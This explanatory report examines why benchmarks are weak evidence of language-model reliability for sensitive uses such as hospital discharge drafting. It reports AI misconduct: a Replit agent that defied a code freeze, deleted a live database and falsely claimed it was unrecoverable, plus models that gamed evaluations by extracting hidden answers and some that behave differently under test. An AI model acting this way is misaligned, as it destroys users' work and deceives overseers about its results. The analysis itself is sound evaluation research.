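# Evaluating language models for reliability and transparency: why the methods lag, and when sensitive deployments would be acceptable

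## What must be shown before a language model is used where errors do serious harm?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train it to predict the next word across enormous quantities of writing, and the same model can then summarise a medical record, answer a legal question or write software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that researchers cannot easily predict which tasks a model will manage, so people run evaluations, which are organised attempts to find out how a model behaves. The best-known kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare models. A hospital, court or benefits office needs more than a comparison, because an error there can harm someone's health or deprive them of their liberty, rights or livelihood. Such uses are called sensitive deployments.

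A 2025 case shows what can go wrong, though the stakes were only commercial. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent nine days building an app with an agent (a model that acts through tools over several steps instead of only answering) from the company Replit. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and by SaaStr's own account the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It still kept changing code, then ran commands that wiped the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data by hand. Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's side, but Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

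Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, discuss this case alongside those of a shopping agent that bought something without the user's confirmation and a New York City chatbot that gave business owners illegal advice. In their reading, the developers' internal assessments had found each system capable, but each failed in use.

Part of the trouble comes from how a model produces text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling routine picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the pick involves chance, the same request can produce different answers. Operators can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the routine always picks the most likely token, which in principle should remove the variation.

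A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. The outputs differed because a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and a different batch size changes the order in which the machine adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 outputs matched, but the model ran more slowly (a separate test load took 42 seconds instead of 26). An operator can therefore make a model's output repeatable, but the repeated output may still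 be wrong.

### Capability, reliability, safety, transparency

People who argue about whether a model is "good enough" often have different properties in mind. Capability is what a model can do, and developers usually report it as average success on tasks. Reliability is narrower and harder to achieve. It means performing as required, without failure, for a stated period or number of uses under stated conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes this definition from older engineering standards and argues that it applies unchanged to language models, even if measuring it becomes much harder. Safety means freedom from intolerable harm, so a system that makes frequent harmless errors is unreliable but may still be safe. Transparency is how much outsiders can learn about what a system is, how its makers tested it and why it gave a particular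 output.

Rabanser and colleagues count safety, meaning limits on how bad a failure gets, as one dimension of reliability. But they leave it out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99 times in 100 and does something catastrophic the other time.

A British study shows that a capable model can still be unreliable. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave a model the coded health records of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and asked it to find problems with their medicines. An experienced clinician assessed the results. The system flagged a problem in every patient who had one (a sensitivity of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.2 to 100), but it got all the issues and the proposed remedy right in only 46.9% of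 patients. Few of the failures came from missing drug knowledge. Errors of context, such as applying a standard guideline to a patient it didn't fit or misunderstanding how care is delivered in practice, outnumbered errors of fact by about six to one.

Only one clinician marked the results. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, dates from August 2025, so a newer one may well do better. Still, the system could notice problems in a record but could not be relied on to get the whole review right. A system can also be reliable and transparent with almost no capability. For example, a hospital printer that attaches the manufacturer's leaflet to each box of tablets hardly ever fails, and nobody wonders why it printed what it did.

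### The model and the system around it

Replit's repairs bear on what exactly one should be judging. The changes that SaaStr lists left the model alone. Replit separated the database that holds test data from the one that holds customers' data, which until then had been one and the same, to SaaStr's surprise. It improved the restore function, gave the agent access to the company's own documentation on backups, and announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. Replit's documentation now has agent sessions connect to the development database. An agent that issued the same destructive command in such a session would wipe test records, and somebody would lose an afternoon. (SaaStr was not wholly satisfied: it doubted that the new arrangements could truly enforce a freeze.)

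The evaluation should cover the whole system, including the model, its instructions, tools, data sources, safeguards and human reviewers. Zhao also counts the sampling settings, the filters and the routing of requests between servers as part of the assessed service. A change to any of these can make earlier test results obsolete.

Even a minor technical choice, such as the format of the input, can greatly change a model's accuracy. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, asked several models to list the drugs that each of 200 synthetic patients was currently taking, and varied only the format of the patients' records. The lists were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a list omits a drug or includes a wrong one. The small model Mistral-7B scored 0.72 on raw data and 0.91 when the records were written as plain English sentences. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did best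 on raw data, scoring 0.996. When the records were given as a chronological timeline, its score fell to 0.87, and it scored zero for 25 of the 200 patients.

The sizes of these effects deserve some caution, because Pator is a single author working with invented patients, and the plain-English format put current medicines under their own heading, which did part of the job for the model. But someone in a hospital's IT department has to pick a format, very likely without thinking of it as a safety decision, and no published score for the model alone will reflect that choice. Evaluators can therefore judge a model's reliability only for a specified system and use.

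### A hospital service as an example

Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital wants a service to draft the medication instructions patients take home, at 1,000 drafts a day. A serious failure is a wrong or missing drug or dose that could put the patient back in hospital, and the hospital proposes a limit of one serious failure in 10,000 drafts. At that limit, the service would produce one seriously wrong draft every ten days, or about 36 a year. How many reached a patient would depend on the clinicians who check the drafts, so their checking is part of the system and needs measuring too.

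The service is hypothetical but realistic. NHS England has built a tool that drafts parts of discharge summaries, and it went live at Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026). The practitioner responsible for the patient has to review each document in full. Elsewhere in London, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, had GPT-4 write summaries for nine patients whose records they had set aside for testing. Doctors would have signed three unchanged and five after minor changes, and they rejected one. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* gives a reason to want such tools, citing more than fifteen years of research in which conventional discharge reports were often late or incomplete, which harmed patients.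 A fair evaluation would therefore compare the tools' summaries with those that tired doctors write, rather than with perfect ones.

*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* contains a clear example of a serious failure. A physician had changed a patient's medicines in several ways, including new instructions for warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous to get wrong. One model's draft left out every medication instruction. In Pator's results, models were also more prone to omit a drug than to add a wrong one in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and format that gave usable output, and the remaining pairing was a tie. Omissions are hard for a reviewing clinician to notice because nothing in the draft draws attention to them.

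To turn "one in 10,000" into something testable, the hospital has to settle three matters that its limit takes for granted.

Whoever deploys a model needs to know its operational profile: the mix of requests and conditions it will meet, and how often each will occur. In Pator's tests, the smaller models began to omit drugs once a patient took more than about seven to ten at a time, so the same software built on such a model could fail at quite different rates in a maternity ward and a ward for the elderly. The number of known faults does not show how often a system will fail. Zhao recalls a classic study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that surfaced, on average, once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five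 years would prevent 0.2. Normand and colleagues' 46.9% would likewise be misleading as a failure rate for an ordinary surgery, because they chose many of their patients for the complexity of their cases, which is a good way to find out how a system fails.

Someone or something then has to decide whether a given draft was a failure. Engineers call this procedure the oracle, and it can be wrong. In the warfarin case, a second model with more detailed instructions produced a draft that mentioned the blood thinners and a new drug, metoprolol, but left out the line telling the patient to stop taking atenolol. The researchers presented this draft as an improvement, and it was. A pharmacist might still mark it as a serious failure, because metoprolol and atenolol are both beta blockers and a patient could go home and take the two together. Such questions can't be settled automatically from patient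 records. Normand and colleagues first looked at whether coded records could supply the right answers, but turned to a clinician after finding that patients' medicines changed about as often after reviews that had recorded a problem (30.8%) as after reviews that had recorded none (30.2%).

Clinicians' judgment is also an imperfect measure. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, blinded reviewers in a Dutch hospital read 292 pairs of summaries. Both reviewers trusted the model's version in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. Distrust is a much looser standard than serious failure, but if about one physician-written summary in twenty does not win both reviewers' trust, the hospital will need a sharper criterion than a reader's general impression to tell whether serious failures are as rare as one draft in 10,000.

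The hospital must also grade errors by severity. A count that treats a misspelt ward name and a missing anticoagulant as equal is of little use. Normand and colleagues used a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death, and asked what would probably happen if someone followed the system's recommendation without further review. The hospital could do the same, applying its limit to the more severe grades and a laxer one to the rest.

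Once these things are settled, two questions remain about the service. The first is how often it will fail seriously with this hospital's patients and in this hospital's routine. The relevant measure is the failure probability per use, which is the chance that one draft from real use ends in a failure of the defined kind. A benchmark score is evidence about this probability only to the extent that the benchmark measures the same thing, an issue researchers call construct validity.

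When a draft leaves out the warfarin, could a clinician or the patient find out why? Asking the system is a poor way to do so. When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent, it generated an explanation that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, and both SaaStr and Fortune repeated it. The explanation may be partly true, but it came from the same process that had just produced a false statement about the backups. Lemkin could check that statement by trying to restore the data, but he had no such test for the explanation.

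## Why is a high benchmark score weak evidence of reliability?

A supplier selling the hospital a drafting service will probably quote a benchmark score. Suppose its model answered 95% of the questions in a medical examination correctly. The hospital can conclude from this that the service will seldom leave the warfarin out of a patient's instructions only if the exam tests the skill that drafting requires and its questions resemble the hospital's cases. The answer key must also be right, the answers must not have been in the model's training data, and the supplier must have tested the model in the set-up that the hospital will use. Each of these conditions has failed in well-known benchmarks.

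### What a score is evidence of

A benchmark is meant to measure an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning, using a chosen set of tasks and a scoring method. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about that quality. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers test traits, such as personality, that they can't observe directly.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from the field's leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested notions such as "harmlessness". Specialists widely accept the rest, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks (52.2% of 78.2%) had an agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or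 statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence of validity was available for 53.4%.

These percentages are approximate. A single reviewer made the main judgments for most papers, and on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the shortage of real-world tasks is probably too large for disagreement between reviewers to explain.

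Even a good benchmark can mislead people who read too much into it. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for what it covers. But each problem also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, so one can't tell from a wrong answer which skill was missing. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models' scores dropped significantly, probably because the models had been trained on the originals. AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

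The supplier's medical exam has a similar limitation. An exam question normally supplies the relevant facts and tests medical knowledge. In Normand and colleagues' study of medication reviews, most of the model's failures came from misjudging the patient's circumstances, and few came from missing drug knowledge. A high exam score is therefore evidence that the model will avoid the less common kind of error.

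Combining many imperfect benchmarks can tell us more about what a model can do, but not how often it will fail to do it on a hospital ward. Psychologists do something similar when they combine dozens of noisy survey questions to measure one personality trait. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested the idea on results from a public leaderboard. The usual statistical methods extracted a common factor from the scores, but it mostly tracked model size. Kearns then built a method that separates size from capability, and it predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the existing approach Kearns compared it with.

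### The questions as a sample

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, therefore separates two quantities that a single percentage tends to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to them.

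The difference matters because the two carry different uncertainty. Suppose a test has n questions, and a model answers each one correctly with some probability p that varies from question to question. An evaluator runs every question K times and averages the results. As an estimate of generalised accuracy, this average has a variance of

(variance of p between questions) / n + (average of p(1 − p)) / (n × K).

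A benchmark score is uncertain because the model can answer the same question inconsistently and because the score depends on which questions were chosen. More runs reduce the uncertainty from inconsistency, but only more questions reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the score is only meant to measure accuracy on the benchmark itself, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, because the questions are fixed.

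In an invented example, a model always gets the same 150 questions right on a 200-question test and the other 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%, but the 95% confidence interval for its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the wider population of questions, runs from about 69% to 81%. A rival that always gets 158 right is certainly better on this test, but might be no better on the wider population.

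Keller and colleagues analysed 22 leading models' results on three common benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The researchers recommend using a generalised linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It produces narrower intervals than plain averaging if its extra assumptions hold.

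It can also distinguish between results with similar averages. The models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about tables of penguins and a set of logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacies, their results on the penguin problems varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to another. This difference would matter to a hospital, because a service that always fails on the same kind of patient requires different precautions from one that fails at random.

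Generalised accuracy is still accuracy on questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the benchmark consists of exam questions, even a perfect estimate of generalised accuracy would show the hospital only how well the model answers exam questions.

### Hard questions and ordinary work

Many benchmark questions were chosen because they are difficult, which makes sense if the aim is to find weaknesses. Engineers call this debug testing. In acceptance testing, the tester treats the system as if it were already in use and asks whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the remaining risk. Zhao compares the two to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, whereas an examiner follows a set protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving. The number of mistakes a learner makes while practising difficult manoeuvres is therefore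 a poor estimate of how often they will crash.

Zhao's example of the IBM faults shows how far the two aims can diverge. A team that fixed a hundred of the rarest faults would have a long list to show its managers, but fixing one common fault would help users ten times as much. (The figure is Zhao's illustration, not a measurement.) Similarly, when a model improves on a benchmark of rare and difficult cases, how much users gain depends on how often such cases turn up in their work.

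Results from a deliberately hard test can support a claim about ordinary use if the tester weights them by how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the hospital's patients take ten or more medicines. The hospital tests 1,000 drafts, half of them for such patients, and counts errors of any severity. It finds errors in 40 of the 500 complex cases (8%) and five of the 500 simpler ones (1%). The raw error rate is 4.5%. Weighted for the hospital's patients, it is 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.35%. On a ward for the elderly where 60% of patients take that many medicines, it would be 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 1% = 5.2%. The raw rate is therefore too high for the hospital as a whole and too low for the ward.

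Statisticians call this importance sampling, and Zhao recommends it so that one set of tests can serve both purposes. It works only if the tester knows the real frequencies and has drawn the cases within each group as they occur in practice. Suppliers who quote a single score usually haven't provided the frequencies or a sample drawn this way.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, shows how uneven a benchmark's mix of cases can be. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identifies 332 of the conversations as concerning mental health. Postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of these (89 conversations), suicidal crisis for 4.5% (15) and psychosis for 0.9% (three). Models' scores on mental health differed from their overall scores by less than 0.05, so the overall scores were not badly misleading about mental health as a whole. But three conversations can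 show very little about how a model responds to someone with psychosis.

Success on hard questions is weaker evidence that a language model can handle ordinary ones than it usually is for a person. One of the three benchmarks in the NIST analysis was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions whose writers had labelled them by level. The labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. Perhaps the writers mislabelled them, but NIST also suggests that different things may be hard for people and models. Kearns cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores, whereas we can safely assume that a doctor who can work out a dose for one patient can do it for another with a different name.

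### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support from two leading benchmarks of programming ability in less than five months. The first, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from real software projects, which OpenAI curated in 2024. A model must change the code so that it passes the tests that serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company abandoned the benchmark because some answer keys were wrong and models had seen some answers.

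The auditors examined 138 problems and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The newsletter article *BYOB* makes clear that this figure applies to problems that OpenAI's best model could not consistently solve, which one would expect to have more faulty tests. People have sometimes quoted it as if it covered the whole benchmark. The auditors found faulty tests in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the problems they did not examine.

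To check for leaks, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash a problem's identification number and a brief hint. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original programmers' fix, including variable names and comments that were not in the problem description. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility of a commercial motive, since a leaked test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. But OpenAI's own model also reproduced fixes, which makes the finding easier to believe.

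Faulty tests and leaked answers push a benchmark score in opposite directions, but their effects may not cancel out. A faulty test lowers the score by marking a good solution wrong, and a leaked answer raises it by letting a model pass a problem it couldn't otherwise solve.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, these tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading because their makers took them from real projects that were never designed as exams. Meanwhile, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

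Those two figures are hard to reconcile with genuine problem-solving alone. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%. To reach 80.3%, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether by guessing what an unclear task required, by remembering the answer or because the tests accepted a wrong solution. This argument depends on the 30% figure, though. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an informal audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. If the share is only 15%, a model could reach 80.3% by solving sound tasks alone.

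Errors in the benchmark's answer key matter more to the hospital as the system gets better. If one in 20 of the key's answers is wrong, the evaluator can still tell a model that fails half the time from one that fails a quarter of the time. But the same key is useless for checking a limit of one serious failure in 10,000, because nearly every recorded failure would come from an error in the key.

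### The software around the model

A benchmark score measures a model together with the software that ran the test. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model its task, carries out its commands and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. The provider, the company whose servers run the model, can also affect the score.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how the research organisation Epoch AI measured several of these effects. Two further comparisons come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both use ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that scores models on how efficiently they play compared with people. Each row below shows the same model under different set-ups.

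| Test | Model | What changed | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | One model, several configurations | Prompt wording and settings | 74% to 80% | The Decoder |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | Scaffold | Up to 11 points | The Decoder |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | Scaffold | Up to 15 points | The Decoder |
| GPQA-Diamond | GLM-4.6 | Provider | Below 40% to about 80% | The Decoder |
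| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | Two memory settings | 13.3% to 38.3% | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra | Harness | 62.7% to 99.9% | ARC Prize |

The causes are often mundane. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, or allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. In the puzzle games, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also began to drop the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning, replaced the dropped messages with summaries and almost tripled the score. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a large gap too, with GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's memory features with its reasoning setting off, compared with 62.7%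 in the standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting.

ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes the comparison fair. The other harness shows how well a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

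A hospital would not run either harness. A ward's drafting service has its own instructions, way of feeding in records and length limits. If it truncates a long record as the official harness truncated a long game, it will drop the oldest entries first, which may include the entry for warfarin.

### Passing without doing the task

A model can also score highly by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule. Evaluators call this cheating, though the word need not imply intent. Developers train models to produce outputs that score well, and an output that exploits the flaw scores as well as one that completes the task.

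METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. In some runs, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer or used trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, a newsletter essay, quotes METR's three estimates. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if such runs counted as failures, about 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

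Someone deciding whether to deploy a system should lean towards the lowest figure, because a run that passes the check without doing the work is a failure for the user. That figure may understate what the model could have done with the loophole closed. The tasks and the model were the same in each case, and the twenty-fourfold spread comes entirely from how the evaluators treated one kind of behaviour.

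The behaviour is common. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that "every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat", according to the same essay. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI disowned it, because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from looking up the repair, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor has a competing model to promote, but that model's score fell by a similar amount.

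A hospital could easily build such a loophole into its own tests. An automatic check that looks for the name of every prescribed drug would pass a draft that names warfarin but gives the wrong dose. If the supplier then tuned the service to do well on the check, the pass rate could rise while the doses stayed wrong.

A high benchmark score is also weaker evidence if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software recognised an emissions test and ran the engine cleanly only while it lasted. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) criticises oversight that relies on benchmarks because they do not capture how models "perform for the test". Adding more questions of the same recognisable kind would only show more precisely how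 the model behaves under test. Inputs that look like ordinary work, such as real discharge records with the patients' details removed, would be harder to recognise as a test.

### What benchmarks are still good for

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, defends them while accepting most of the criticism. In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he reviews the complaints about narrow aims, gaming and poor transfer to the real world, and concludes that they are all true. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Although statisticians advise researchers to lock test data away, machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over it for years, and the field still advanced. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark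 Art* (2026) presents him as thinking that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

Hardt's explanation rests on the difference between rankings and scores. For most of the 2010s, image recognition researchers competed on a dataset called ImageNet, and models that did better on it generally did better on other datasets too. Researchers later trained the main models of the period from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size, and the models ranked in the same order. Their accuracy, however, did not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of a benchmark is the ranking.

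This is a good defence of benchmarks as a way to choose between methods, and the results can be impressive. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites the 2024 Nobel Prize that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared for predicting protein structures, a field where researchers had long competed on a common test. That test was unusually similar to how the programs would be used. Its organisers asked for protein structures that laboratories had not yet published, so the answers could not leak, and biologists wanted the programs to make this same kind of prediction.

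Hardt's argument is much less useful for deciding whether to accept or reject a system. If model A reliably outranks model B, the hospital knows which to try first, but not whether A will fail seriously once in 100 drafts or once in 100,000. Its limit is one in 10,000, so it needs to know A's absolute failure rate, and Hardt found that absolute performance did not carry over from one dataset to another.

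Hardt also doubts that rankings of language models are as stable as those of the ImageNet era. Developers train their models on different and often undisclosed parts of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Many leaderboards now combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to such a leaderboard can change the order of the best ones. When evaluators use one model to mark another, the marker is biased in its own favour. Even the best statistical correction for this bias reduces the human marking needed by at most half once the new model is as good as the marker.

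Iranmanesh (2026) makes a different objection. She agrees that benchmarking was not a mistake, but argues that when any one criterion dominates, people neglect what it cannot measure, and they overlook the omissions because the system seems to be working. A plausible example is how often a model fails badly in a particular workplace.

Benchmarks therefore remain useful for shortlisting models, following the field's progress, finding faults and checking that an update has not made a model worse. According to Zhao, a benchmark can also contribute to an acceptance decision if its cases match the intended use, its definition of failure matches the user's and someone has worked out the uncertainty. The hospital could build such a test from a random sample of its own past discharges, with pharmacists agreeing on what each set of instructions should have contained. The test would be of little interest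 to anyone comparing models in general, but a good score on it would be better evidence for the hospital than 95% on the medical exam.

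## How is reliability measured, and how reliable are current models?

Suppose the hospital builds a test from its own past discharges, runs its drafting service on it once and finds that 90% of the drafts are right. Two different services could produce that score. Service A has a 90% chance of getting any given patient's draft right on each run. Service B fails on the same 10% of patients every time, perhaps because it misreads one ward's records, and gets the rest right. If the hospital ran every case five times, B would succeed all five times on 90% of cases, and A on about 59% (0.9⁵).

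Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score called outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Service A's outcome consistency is therefore 0.64 and B's is 1. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

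Once the hospital has found the cases that B gets wrong, doctors can write those drafts by hand. They can't do this with A's failures, which could turn up anywhere. But if A's failures are independent, the hospital could raise its success rate to about 97% by generating three drafts and keeping the version that at least two of them agree on. Running B three times would only repeat the error. A model's consistency therefore determines which precautions will work, though it isn't always an advantage.

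### Four dimensions and their metrics

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They compared how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency also covers how an agent gets to its result. Two successful runs may take different steps, which makes the agent's work harder to audit. One may also cost many times as much as the other.

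Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The tester runs the tasks normally, runs them again with something altered, and divides the second accuracy by the first, capping the result at 1. The researchers made tools fail, changed formats without changing content, and reworded the instructions. For example, one doctor may type "discharge meds pls" and another may write a full sentence, but both should get the same list of drugs.

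Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence helps a user decide when to trust it. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. To measure it, the tester groups tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, takes the average of the gaps weighted by group size, and subtracts the result from 1. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher confidence to the tasks that succeed. To measure it, the tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

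An agent can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose the drafting service reports 90% confidence in every draft, and 90% of them are right. That doesn't help a pharmacist who has time to check only 100 of the day's 1,000 drafts decide which to check. A service that reported 60% for every good draft and 50% for every bad one would be badly calibrated, but the pharmacist could use its scores to pick out the bad drafts. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

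The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. One high-severity violation in 100 tasks therefore produces the same score as four low-severity ones, so the hospital should look at frequency and severity separately.

Reliability engineers have begun to adopt the scheme. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) keeps the four dimensions and adds recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure) and governability (whether they can audit and constrain the system over time). It also recommends reporting how often a system succeeds on every one of several repeated runs, the figure that separated A from B.

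### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent must browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and may change bookings or pay refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

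Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, and they made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, because ordinary users have no access to a model's internal signals.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, publishes the scores. Higher is better in every row.

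| Dimension | What the metric covers | Calculation | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity of action sequences between runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Changed formats | Accuracy with changes ÷ normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
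| Robustness | Reworded instructions | Accuracy with rewording ÷ normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs ranked correctly | 0.54–0.75 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Severity | 1 − average severity of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

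Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability (the average of the first three dimensions) improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The consistency scores are easier to interpret as the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. With five runs, a task that succeeds four times scores 0.36 and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The best average on the tracker, 0.87, therefore means the agent had mixed results on between 14% and 20% of tasks. For the least consistent agent, the share was between 47% and 70%. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has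 more ways of attempting a task.

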